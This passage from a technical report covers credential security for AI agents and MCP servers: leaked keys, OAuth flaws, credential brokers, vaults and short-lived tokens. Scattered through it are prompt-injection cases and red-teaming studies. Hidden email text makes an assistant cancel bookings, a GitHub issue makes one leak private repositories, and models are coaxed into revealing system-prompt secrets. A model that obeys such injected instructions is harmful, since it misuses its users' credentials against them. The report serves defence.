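A remote MCP server is a web service that many people's applications can use. A user logs in through a browser, and the user's application keeps an OAuth token for the MCP server. The server keeps a second credential for the outside service it connects to. This credential may be one key for all users or a token for the user's own account on that service, and it never has to be sent to the user's computer.

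| Where the credential is | Who can read it | Who can change it or redirect it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file on a laptop | The user, the laptop's administrator and programs the user runs | The same |
| Memory of a local MCP server | The laptop's administrator and whoever wrote the server's code | The same |
| Application's token for a remote MCP server | The user, the laptop's administrator and programs the user runs | The same |
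| Remote MCP server's credential for the outside service | The server's administrator and whoever wrote its code | The same |

Moving to a remote MCP server takes the keys off employees' laptops but puts everyone's credentials under one administrator, as a LiteLLM gateway does. That administrator may be able to read the token for every employee's mailbox.

When a service runs its own MCP server, customers don't have to trust another company. Atlassian, which makes ticket and wiki software, runs its own and accepts only OAuth logins. Winterford and colleagues compared this server with an older one from outside developers, which ran locally. If the older server's settings contained both a password and an OAuth credential, it used the password.

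But an agent using the remote servers they examined had all the rights of the user who approved it. For example, Atlassian's customers could not let an agent edit wiki pages without also letting it change tickets.

### Keys in readable files

In April 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* that Anthropic's Claude Desktop app kept keys as plain text in a local settings file whose permissions let every user of the Mac read it. The AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf saved chat logs with the same permissions, including any keys that users had typed.

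An attacker can also do harm by replacing a stored token. Trail of Bits found that an MCP server for the design tool Figma saved the user's token in a file that other users could edit on some machines. An attacker could replace it with a token for their own account, and the victim might then save confidential designs to that account.

Two months later, Winterford and colleagues found the same read permissions on the default settings files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and the code editor VS Code. They also found setups that worked only if the file contained the key itself, so users could not keep it somewhere safer.

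Other users of the same computer may be less of a danger than these permissions suggest, because macOS also checks the permissions of the folders above a file, and it normally blocks other users from the folder that contains Claude Desktop's settings. Malware running under Tom's account is a bigger danger, because it has his access to that folder. Backups can also copy the file to a place where other people can read it.

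Trail of Bits gave examples of MCP servers that stored keys this way but did not count them. Okta's report includes a count by GitGuardian, a firm that searches for leaked secrets. GitGuardian scanned code repositories from an unofficial directory of MCP servers and found that 202 of them, or 5.2%, contained at least one secret. The count covers only code that developers published, so it does not show how many users have keys in readable files.

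Okta's own count covered plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, not MCP servers. Okta found from published configuration files that 75% of the plugins supported API keys, 20% supported passwords and only 5% supported OAuth. The report does not give the number of plugins, and the figures cover the authentication methods the plugins supported, which may differ from those customers used.

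Trail of Bits recommends OAuth tokens with short lifetimes and narrow scopes. If a service accepts only API keys, the MCP server should keep them in the operating system's encrypted credential store, such as the macOS keychain. Malware might still get a key while the server is using it, but could no longer copy it from an unencrypted file.

### Passwords saved with an approved command

A user can also save a credential without meaning to. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Claude Code then saves either a general pattern or the exact command in a settings file in the project folder. If it saves the exact command, the file will contain any password in that command as plain text. A developer who publishes the project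 on GitHub may publish this file too.

In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public repositories. Of these, 1,379 were in 1,122 current copies of the approved-command file. The other 1,160 were in older versions of that file, in settings files that teams share on purpose, and in saved transcripts of agents' sessions. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) incorrectly gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the current files.

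Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file, and about 1.1% of them contained a secret. It counted a value as a secret if it matched the format of a known type of key, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, so the total may include expired credentials, although one company it warned confirmed that its key still worked. The total also excludes passwords that were not next to a public address.

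It also leaves out private repositories, where secrets are more common. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) finds at least one secret of any kind in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones. Software packages can also contain the file. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports an earlier scan of about 46,500 packages, in which 33 of the 428 copies of the file had working credentials in them.

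To keep the file out of published projects, Claude Code adds it to a list of files that Git, the program developers use to record and publish changes, should ignore. But that list stays on one developer's computer and isn't shared with the project, and it has no effect once someone has added the file to the project's history.

TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said the cases arose when people created the files and added them to projects by hand. Apiiro's data suggest this is only part of the explanation, because Claude was listed as co-author of a change to the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced. A developer might have asked for some of those changes, but Claude Code was evidently involved in many of them.

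Cherny said his team was looking for ways to prevent the leaks and might add a scan for secrets, but an ordinary scanner would miss some. According to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), two widely used scanners both missed the secrets in 215 of the 1,122 files, because a password in a command can look like any other word. A safer design would save a general pattern, or a reference to a secret stored elsewhere. Developers whose secrets are already public should replace them before deleting the file, since copies of the project may survive.

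### How many remote servers ask who is calling

A remote MCP server needs to check its callers, because otherwise a stranger can use its tools with whatever credentials the server holds. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) measured how many do. The researchers found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that index machines on the internet, then sent each the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of those that replied by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

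They found that 3,233 servers, or 40.55%, required no login. Another 2,428 used OAuth and 2,312 used a fixed token or key.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were for tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database that gave any caller access to more than 5,000 records. The 40.55% figure is good evidence that missing logins are common, but it greatly overstates the share of servers with valuable data. The search engines also miss servers on private networks.

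In December 2026, Aleinikov reported in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* that 53% of 8,774 remote servers required no login. He used data from a different source, so this figure does not show that the problem grew.

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one machine. Its first version, released in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate callers, and OAuth became the required method for network logins in March 2025. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not follow the newer rules. The latest revision, from July 2026, may not make compliance easier, since Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that it leaves more of the enforcement to developers.

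### The commonest faults in OAuth logins

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The flaws are in a step between the user approving an application and the application receiving a token. After the user approves, the login service sends the user's browser to the application's return address with a one-time authorization code, which the application exchanges for a token.

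The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was that the login service let anyone register an application with any return address. MCP servers often let applications register themselves because there are too many for the operator to add by hand. An attacker can register an application with their own return address and send a user a link to the genuine login page. If the user approves the request, the login service sends an authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token with the user's rights.

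The login service should accept only approved patterns of return addresses. Since November 2025, the preferred method under MCP's rules has instead been to identify an application by a web address where its developer publishes its details, including the return addresses that may receive authorization codes.

On 81 servers, an attacker could bypass a protection called PKCE. With PKCE, the application creates a secret value for each login and at first sends only a scrambled version. It must send the original when it exchanges the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it. These servers accepted logins without PKCE or with a weak form that sends the original value at the start. The login service can fix this by refusing both. PKCE does not stop the registration attack, because the attacker starts that login and creates the secret value.

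On 72 servers, the approval page did not show where the authorization code would be sent. Applications on a laptop usually receive the code at an address on the same machine, where a malicious program could pose as the real application. Showing the address and a warning gives the user a chance to notice, though many people would approve the request anyway.

A rarer group of flaws arises because a remote MCP server often logs in to another service for the user. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that the outside service can treat such a server as a single application, however many applications connect through it. Once the user has approved the server, the outside service may skip its approval page next time. An attacker's application can then get access through the same server without the user's agreement, which makes the server a confused deputy. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration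 Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) records a flaw of this type in FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers. To prevent this, the MCP server should ask for the user's approval separately for each application.

### What 119 servers can show

If the 119 servers were a random sample, the researchers could be fairly confident that at least 97% of all servers had a flaw. If a share *p* of all servers had no flaw, the chance of finding none of them in a sample of 119 would be (1 − *p*)^119, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.025.

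Zhou and colleagues started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised self-registration, because registering with the others by hand would have taken too long. Their sample was therefore far from random.

| Reason for removal | Servers removed | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 387 | 731 |
| No login required after all | 32 | 699 |
| Self-registration did not work | 50 | 649 |
| Connection or test failed | 207 | 442 |
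| Company access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Login completed without the user | 7 | 119 |

Company access controls protected the largest group of servers the researchers could not test, and those servers may well be more secure than the rest. If none of the untested servers had a flaw, the share of flawed servers among the 649 would be 18%. The true share is probably much higher, but we can't tell from this sample how much higher. The sample also provides no evidence about registration flaws on the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise self-registration.

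The flaws also vary widely in severity, from a missing line on an approval page to one that lets an attacker take over an account. Flawed logins are common outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers had left at least one known threat unaddressed. An attacker could bypass PKCE on 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers, so MCP may be worse in that respect.

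The individual findings are fairly reliable because the researchers checked all 379 of their tool's alerts by hand and discarded 54. They report 325 flaws, but their counts for each type add up to 335. Nine of the flaws received CVE numbers.

### A server that chose the login service

Zhou and colleagues assumed that the MCP server itself was trustworthy. In September 2026 the maintainers of MCP's official Python SDK, ready-made code for building MCP software, disclosed a flaw that a malicious server could exploit.

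An MCP server specifies which login service a connecting application should use. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the SDK did not always check this information. A malicious server could name an attacker's login service, or show the user the genuine one but direct the application to exchange the resulting authorization code elsewhere. The application then sent the attacker the code, the PKCE value and the client secret, a long-lived credential that identifies the application to the login service. The attacker could use them to get a token from the genuine service.

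This is redirection, as in n8n's MCP connector, but here the server supplied the false address. PKCE did not help because, according to the draft Model Context Protocol specification, the application sends the secret value to the attacker along with the code.

The flaw was rated more severe for applications that log in without a person (7.5) than for others (6.5). Suppose Harrow's nightly shipping job uses the SDK and holds a client secret for the finance system, and Joan can choose which MCP servers the job contacts. She could have added her own server and received the secret that night without anyone approving a login.

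Applications were at risk if they used the SDK's OAuth features to connect over a network to a server they did not fully control. MCP servers built with the SDK were not affected, nor were applications that connected only to local servers.

| Series | Affected versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

The fixed versions work out which login service to expect before fetching its details, and refuse a different one. Upgrading alone does not protect applications that log in without a person, because the developer must also state which login service the credentials belong to. If the developer doesn't, version 1.30.0 gives only a warning that Python hides by default, so a company could install the update and not realize it is still exposed.

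Developers should also clear the application registrations saved by older versions, because these are not tied to a particular login service. If an application may have contacted an untrusted server, its owner needs to replace the client secret and revoke the tokens at the genuine login service.

The maintainers released the checks on 7 September, but the flaw still had no CVE number on 29 September. Months earlier, in early 2026, Billieres had described the same kind of attack in *MCP OAuth metadata credential theft* and reported that Anthropic had confirmed his analysis but that no patch was available.

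## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

In the MCP Python SDK flaw, the application held a client secret and sent it to whatever address an outside server specified. A credential broker keeps the credential away from the model and its tools, and adds it only to requests to an address someone has approved beforehand.

### One request in three designs

Suppose Harrow Freight books lorries onto ferries through a ferry company's online service. Harrow's API key for the service lets anyone who holds it look up, change and cancel bookings. Tom asks the assistant when tonight's lorry sails, and the assistant needs the key to find out.

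Harrow's developer could write the key into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before Tom's question. The model would then copy the key into its request. The developer could instead put the key in an environment variable, where the booking lookup tool can read it, and the model would receive only the sailing time. With a broker, the tool sends its request without a key, and the broker adds the key before forwarding the request.

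The table shows what three attackers could obtain in each design. A hijacked model is one that follows an attacker's injected instructions.

| Where the key is | Hijacked model | Malicious tool | Administrator of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The key | The key, if the model passes it on | The key, by reading the prompt |
| Tool's environment | Use of the tool, and the key if a program prints it | The key, if the tool runs in the same environment | The key, if the role includes access to the server's settings |
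| Broker | Use of the connection | Use of the connection | Use of the connection, and the key if the role includes changing the address |

The first design depends on the model keeping a secret, which most models can't do reliably. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. A researcher then steered an AI agent that tried to persuade the models to reveal the code, and 296 did at least once. Another 50 were still pending, and the researchers had dropped the remaining 17. More than half of the successful attempts used a language other than English, most often French.

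This result does not show how often a model would leak a real key, because the test required only one success, which is also all a thief needs, and the prompt did not present the code as a key.

*ContextLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker can design a tool so that an agent chooses it and passes it the agent's context, such as the conversation so far. If the context contains a key, the attacker receives the key too. The attacker may not have to persuade the model to break a rule.

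The second design keeps the key out of the prompt, but the key can still reach the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Some skills print their environment variables for debugging, and the agent's software can pass that output to the model. A hijacked model that can run commands in the same environment could also print the variables.

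A broker is a separate program that holds the keys so that the agent doesn't have to. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit had found keys in startup scripts, in files that every user of a machine could read, and in agents' working folders. The deployment now runs a broker beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but cannot read the keys.

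### How a vault adds the key

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a broker called Corvic Security Vault. With this vault, Tom's question would lead to the following steps:

1. Before Tom asks anything, someone at Harrow creates a connector, a record that contains the ferry company's address, the key and the name of the header that should carry it.
2. The agent's code receives the connector's identifier but not the key.
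3. The code sends a request to look up the booking, with no key in it.
4. The vault compares the request's destination with the connector's address.
5. If they match, the vault adds the key and sends the request. If they don't match, it withholds the key.
6. The ferry company's reply goes back to the agent.

n8n's domain limit kept failing for lack of a central check like this one.

The reply in the last step does not normally contain the key, but some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages. If those parts include the key, a broker that passes the reply on unchanged would give the key to the agent.

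### Sixteen checks on one product

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on the vault. In each, a Python program in the product's sandbox had access to one connector, either for GitHub or for FRED, a service that publishes economic data. The program searched for the key where an attacker might look and tried to have it sent to the wrong place.

| What the program tried | Result |
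|---|---|
| Call GitHub through the connector, with no key in the code | GitHub accepted the call |
| Search 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations | No key |
| Inspect its own request before it left | No key |
| Call three services that repeat whatever they receive | No key in any reply |
| Call OpenAI with only the GitHub or FRED connector available | OpenAI rejected the call for lack of a key |
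| Ask the cloud's metadata service for a token | No answer within six seconds |

All 16 checks had the expected security result. The successful GitHub call matters as much as the failed searches, because a sandbox with no keys and no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

The FRED connector failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the URL. FRED rejected the request, and nothing leaked. Only the GitHub experiment shows the vault both adding a key to requests for the right address and withholding it from others.

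The experiments are a useful check of one product by its own makers, but they don't measure how well brokers work in general. Kenney and colleagues did not repeat the checks without the vault, test the vault against a hijacked language model or measure any delay. They therefore have no leak rates to compare, and they warn that 16 hand-picked checks can't be used to estimate how often leaks occur.

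They also did not test what happens if an approved service redirects a request or comes under an attacker's control. They did not verify who can administer the vault, and Harrow would need to know whether Joan can.

### Leak rates with and without a broker

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) made the comparison that Kenney and colleagues did not, testing a broker against two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. The broker, also called CapSeal, is experimental and runs on the same machine as the agent. The tests used API keys and keys for SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote machine and run commands there.

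| Measure | Credential given to the agent | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that exposed an API key | 100% | 0% |
| Attempts that exposed an SSH key | 0% | 0% |
| Attempts at unauthorized use that succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Typical time for a web request | 0.160 ms | 0.309 ms |
| Typical time for an SSH command | 7.470 ms | 7.678 ms |

The tests in the first row used fixed prompts and scripted programs. They show that a key given to the agent can appear in the agent's output, and that a key kept in the broker did not. Real attacks on an agent that holds its own key would sometimes fail, so the true difference is probably smaller than 100 percentage points.

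The third row provides no evidence that the broker prevents misuse, because the unauthorized requests also failed without it. The requests may have been too easy to block. Jin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.7% for their success rate. With their method, the upper limit after no successes in *n* attempts is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), so each result appears to come from about 100 attempts.

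The delay CapSeal adds is too small to matter. It nearly doubled the time for a web request, but the increase was only 0.149 milliseconds, and a language model usually takes seconds to answer. The requests went to services on the same machine, so the times exclude ordinary network delays.

CapSeal does not protect keys from someone with full control of the machine, who could read the broker's memory or replace its software. Jin and colleagues excluded this attacker from their tests. Special hardware could make such an attack harder, but at most companies the people who run the broker's server will still be able to get the keys.

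### Misusing a key without learning it

A broker can prevent disclosure of a credential and still allow its misuse. Disclosure means an attacker learns the credential's value. Misuse means the attacker gets a product to do something harmful with the credential, perhaps without ever seeing it.

Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden text telling Harrow's assistant to cancel tonight's ferry bookings, and Tom asks the assistant to summarize the email. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it sends the broker a cancellation request bound for the ferry company's real address. A broker that checks only the address will add the key, and the ferry company will cancel the bookings. Harrow's lorries are then stuck at the port, even though the attacker has not stolen anything.

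Serpa and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025 involving GitHub's MCP connection. A developer asked an AI assistant to look at a project's open issues, which are public reports about the project. One issue contained an attacker's instructions, and the assistant published data from the developer's private repositories. Hiding the developer's GitHub token from the assistant would not have helped, because all the requests went to GitHub.

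Kenney and colleagues recognize this limit. They scored eight threats before and after adding the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection hidden in documents fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connector with too many rights only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because hiding a key does not reduce what it can do.

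Preventing disclosure still helps even if misuse remains possible. An attacker who can only work through the broker loses access when Harrow disconnects the agent, unlike one who has copied the key. The broker can also record every request, which helps Harrow find out which bookings it has to make again.

A broker can also check the action. CapSeal can limit a credential to certain operations, request formats and a set number of uses, so Harrow could let the assistant look up bookings but not cancel them. A read-only key from the ferry company, if it offers one, would be safer still because its limit would hold even if the broker failed. For actions the assistant needs to take, such as changing a booking, Kenney and colleagues recommend human approval.

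These limits can get lost when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize invoices. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent without mentioning that it was only supposed to read. The second agent has a valid credential for payments. The finance system can verify the credential but not what the user asked for.

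*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived, signed token that lists what it may do. An agent can pass on fewer rights than it has, but never more, so the second agent in the invoice example would receive only permission to read. The broker checks these tokens with about 160 lines of ordinary code, without using a model. In the study, the broker blocked all four attacks, including a confused deputy and a stolen token, while the standard setup allowed all four. These results demonstrate the method but don't show how it would perform in a large company.

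### Why the model should not choose the address

With a broker that has a fixed address, the model doesn't have to decide where to send credentials, a decision models often get wrong. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models invented passwords and asked them to log in through links, some of which led to fake or insecure pages. In those cases, the rate at which models sent the information to an unauthorized page ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

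Giving the models the correct domain and telling them to compare it with the link helped. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. But models often checked only the name and overlooked an unencrypted connection, on which others could read the password. When a user asked it to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 overlooked the unencrypted connection in 90.6% of the cases that had one.

Warnings also made the models less useful. When sorting an inbox for a user who had asked them to be cautious, the five commercial models leaked little but completed at most 4.2% of the genuine logins. A broker can compare the address and require encryption in ordinary code, so it does not have to sacrifice usefulness for safety in this way.

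Somebody still has to set the address. If Joan can change the ferry connector's address and the vault keeps the saved key after the change, she can still get the key by pointing the connector at a server she controls. Harrow can restrict who may edit connectors, and the broker's design can also prevent an address change from exposing the key.

### Anthropic's vaults

Anthropic has a broker for agents that run in its Managed Agents service. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a customer saves credentials in a vault, where secrets are write-only, and chooses which vaults an agent may use. For a tool that expects a key in an environment variable, the agent's sandbox contains only a meaningless placeholder. Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the key when a request leaves the sandbox for an approved address.

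Anthropic ties a credential for an MCP server to that server's address and does not let anyone change the address later. If Joan pointed the agent at her own server, Anthropic would find no matching credential and connect without one. To use the finance team's credential with a new address, she would have to archive the old record, which erases the secret, and enter the secret again, so she would need to know it already. This protects against redirection better than hiding the key on a settings page does.

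Credentials stored as environment variables are protected from being sent to an attacker's server only if the customer lists the approved addresses. Anthropic strongly recommends a list but doesn't require one. Without one, anyone who could instruct the agent might have it send the placeholder to their own server, and Anthropic would replace the placeholder with the real key.

A key can also leak through an approved service. By default, Anthropic replaces placeholders with real keys in both the headers and the content of a request. A hijacked agent could write a placeholder into a shared note, and the real key might appear there. Customers can prevent this by allowing replacement only in headers, where most services expect a key.

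Vaults do not stop the wrong person from using a credential. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace (a division of a customer's account) could use the vaults in it when starting an agent. Someone outside the finance team who had such a key could start an agent with the team's vault and have it do whatever the team's credential allowed.

Some software does not work with placeholders. A program may reject a placeholder because it does not look like a real key. Some services require a signature calculated from the key, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is wrong. If a program exchanges the key for a temporary token, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange outside the sandbox and save the token in the vault.

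### Docker's proxy

Docker's Sandboxes product runs AI agents in isolated environments on a user's computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker that runs on the same computer, outside the sandbox. The broker adds keys only to encrypted requests, so it would have avoided the mistake that Claude Opus 4.8 often made.

| | Anthropic's vaults | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the key | Anthropic | The user's computer, usually in the operating system's credential store |
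| Who approves the addresses | Whoever saves the credential | The user, except for setups that Docker supplies |
| Changing an approved address | Not possible for an MCP server | Possible by editing a file |
| If a service returns a secret | A new token reaches the agent | The proxy hides some secrets but may miss others |

Docker's approvals are easier to change than Anthropic's, but they are stored in a file outside the sandbox. A hijacked agent should not be able to edit that file unless the user has shared its folder with the sandbox. A malicious program running elsewhere under the user's account could edit it, but it would still have to get past the product's other rules on where each key may go.

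Docker's proxy checks some replies for the key it has just sent and masks any copy it recognizes. Docker warns that this "cannot guarantee that a secret stays hidden", because a service might, for example, split the key into several parts. Developers can also let an agent's OAuth tokens enter the sandbox in readable form, which removes much of the protection.

An attacker can misuse an SSH key without ever seeing it. Docker keeps SSH keys outside the sandbox, but by default it lets many agents request signatures made with them. A hijacked agent could therefore log in to any server that accepts the key and is reachable from the sandbox. Jin and colleagues rejected this approach for CapSeal, which runs only approved commands on an approved server and never lets the agent request arbitrary signatures. Their design is safer, but it would disrupt tools that expect to make their own SSH connections.

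### Where a broker fits among MCP defences

A broker is one of several places to stop an attack on an agent. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks on MCP systems by which of six parts of the system should stop each one first. It assigns credential theft to the host, the application that contains the model and turns its output into actions. This supports the case for a broker, since the host can check a request in ordinary code before anything leaves the host.

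The study also suggests that companies cannot rely on existing MCP security products to do this. It examined 13 defences, and the best covered only five of the 13 attacks (38%) assigned to the host. By contrast, one product covered every attack assigned to the registries from which companies download MCP servers. The study does not describe any of the defences as a credential broker.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues counted a defence as covering an attack if its design could reasonably detect, block or limit it. They did not run the attacks, so a product counted as covering one might still fail to stop it. They also report inconsistent figures for attacks on network connections, with only one product offering any coverage in the text but three in the table. The percentages are a rough guide to which parts of MCP have received the most attention.

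A broker controls only the requests that go through it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes another broker, points out that an agent may have built-in tools that bypass the broker. If the broker has the only copy of each key, such a tool cannot log in to anything. Harrow would therefore have to delete the old copies from prompts, settings files and environment variables. It should also replace every key that a model has already received.

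## Limiting administrators and stolen tokens

A credential broker keeps a key away from the model, but someone still has to administer the broker. Joan, or an outsider who has taken over her account, may be able to change where Harrow Freight's assistant sends the finance team's key. Harrow can restrict what an administrator's account can do and use short-lived credentials, so a stolen one soon stops working.

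### Keys that an administrator can replace but not read

A write-only field accepts a new key and never returns the saved one. When Joan opens the settings page, the server reports only that a key exists, perhaps with its last four characters and the date someone entered it. A write-only field would have prevented the read-back flaw in AI Engine.

The developer has to apply the rule to every function that returns settings, including exports and the interface that other programs use. The main drawback is that nobody can look up a lost key, so if Harrow moves to another assistant, someone has to create a new key at each provider. A write-only field also can't stop an administrator who can run code on the server, as LiteLLM's administrators can, from reading the keys.

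It also doesn't stop redirection, because the product still sends the key to whatever address Joan sets. To prevent that, the server can erase the saved key whenever someone changes the address. Joan can still point the assistant at a server she controls, but the assistant will have no key to send until someone in finance enters it again.

The server has to erase the key before it sends anything. LiteLLM's connection test used unsaved settings, so a rule that ran only when settings were saved would have missed it. The server should also erase the key if someone turns off encryption or adds a proxy (a server that relays requests), because either change could expose the key without altering the provider's address.

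This inconveniences honest administrators. If the model provider moves its service to a new address, the assistant stops working until the key's owner re-enters it, which could take days if she is on holiday. Providers seldom change addresses, so the inconvenience seems worth accepting.

### A list of destinations at the network edge

Both rules depend on developers applying them everywhere, which n8n's developers did not do with their domain limits. A list of approved destinations enforced at the edge of Harrow's network can work even if the product's own checks fail.

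Harrow's firewall stops the assistant's server from contacting the internet directly. Every outgoing request has to go through an egress proxy, which forwards requests only to destinations on the list. If Joan redirects a key to her own server, or an intruder tries to send out a file of passwords, the proxy refuses the connection.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises operators to consider egress proxies, mainly to block requests to internal machines. Blocking only those requests would still let a key go to any public server, so Harrow also needs the list. The same guide warns that a permitted address may redirect the caller elsewhere, so the proxy has to check each new destination. An attacker can also change the IP address behind a domain name between the check and the request. The guide suggests using the same IP address for both.

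A thief may still be able to send stolen keys to a destination on the list. If Harrow approves a file storage service, the thief can send them to his own account there, because the proxy can normally read the destination's name but not the contents of an encrypted request. Someone also has to update the list whenever Harrow adds a tool, and an assistant that browses the web can't work with a short list. If another firm hosts the assistant, Harrow can't put its own proxy in front of it.

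### Dividing the administrator's role

Joan chooses models, sets spending limits and adds users, none of which requires control of the finance team's keys. Harrow can create one role for editing connections and another for managing keys, and give the second to someone in finance. The right to change the address must also belong to the second role, because if Joan kept it, she could still send the key to a different address.

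Joan must also not be able to give herself the other role. Harrow can require a second person to approve any change to roles, keys or addresses. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of protection to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys.

A second person's approval stops an attacker who controls one account, but not one who controls two, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. Requiring the approver to use a physical device is stronger, as long as nobody can use a stolen token to turn off the requirement.

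Approvals cause delays, and people who get too many requests stop reading them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, compares frequent approval requests from AI agents to "MFA bombing", in which attackers send login requests until the user accepts one. Someone who sees two address changes a month is more likely to read them than someone who gets fifty requests a day. Harrow also needs a way to make urgent changes at night, such as an emergency account that alerts several people when anyone uses it. Separate roles may not be practical at a firm of ten people.

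Harrow can also give Joan her administrator rights only when she needs them. If she does administration for four of the 168 hours in a week, an intruder who takes over her account at a random moment has about a 2% chance of finding those rights active. He could wait until they are active or request them himself, so each request should require a new login check or another person's approval. Any administrator account he creates while the rights are active will still work after they expire. Joan will have to wait before each piece of work, which matters most in an emergency.

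Alerts can shorten the time a thief has to use what he took, though they do not prevent the theft. Harrow should send one when someone changes a destination, adds a key, creates an administrator or turns off logging, and Joan should not be the only person who receives it. The product must report each change as it happens, because someone who redirects a key can restore the original address a minute later, and a nightly comparison of the settings would show no difference. Alerts also take up staff time, and a team that gets too many will start to ignore them.

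### A permanent key and a one-hour token

Suppose a thief steals a credential from Harrow and nobody notices for 30 days. He wants to run AI models, which would cost Harrow $50 an hour, and to download the customer records, which would take 20 minutes.

A stolen permanent key works for all 30 days, or 720 hours, and costs Harrow 720 × $50 = $36,000. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has between 0 and 60 minutes left, or 30 on average, so the average cost is $25. The thief can finish the download if at least 20 minutes remain, and the chance of that is (60 − 20) / 60, or two in three.

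| | Permanent key | One-hour token | One-hour token that the thief can renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the thief can use it | 720 hours | 30 minutes on average, 1 hour at most | 720 hours |
| Cost of running models | $36,000 | $25 on average, $50 at most | $36,000 |
| Chance of finishing the download | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The short lifetime prevents nearly all the cost of running models but protects the customer records much less. Five-minute tokens would stop this download, but the assistant would then need at least 288 tokens a day instead of 24. It would also stop working soon after the login server failed.

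Running models can cost much more than in this example. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) links to a report that attackers stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 of AI credits.

### When the thief can get new tokens

A one-hour limit does little if the thief also has a refresh token or the application's client secret, or controls a machine that can request tokens from its cloud provider. In each case, the thief can keep renewing access until someone cuts it off.

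Refresh token rotation can expose this kind of theft. Each time an application renews its access, the login server issues a new refresh token and cancels the old one. Suppose a thief copies the assistant's refresh token and uses it at 10:20. At 11:00 the assistant tries to use its own copy, which has been cancelled. This second attempt shows that two parties have the same token, but not which one is the thief, so the login server cancels the newer refresh token as well, and Joan has to connect the assistant again.

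The thief's access token may still work until 11:20, because many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the login server whether it has been revoked. If the assistant connects only once a night, the thief could have almost a day before the login server detects anything.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires refresh token rotation for public clients, which are applications that cannot keep a secret, such as programs on a laptop. The rule does not cover applications that have a client secret, though an intruder on a company's server may be able to steal both the secret and the refresh token.

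Short token lifetimes do not stop a thief who has a login service's signing key, because he can make his own tokens and date each one as new. Mascellino describes a case in which foreign attackers used a mistakenly exposed signing key to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The services that accepted the tokens should have rejected them, because the key was meant for consumer accounts.

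### Exchanging one token for another

A stolen token is also less useful if it works in only one system. Token exchange, which the standard RFC 8693 defines, lets an application trade a token for one that works elsewhere. Suppose Tom asks the assistant to look up an invoice:

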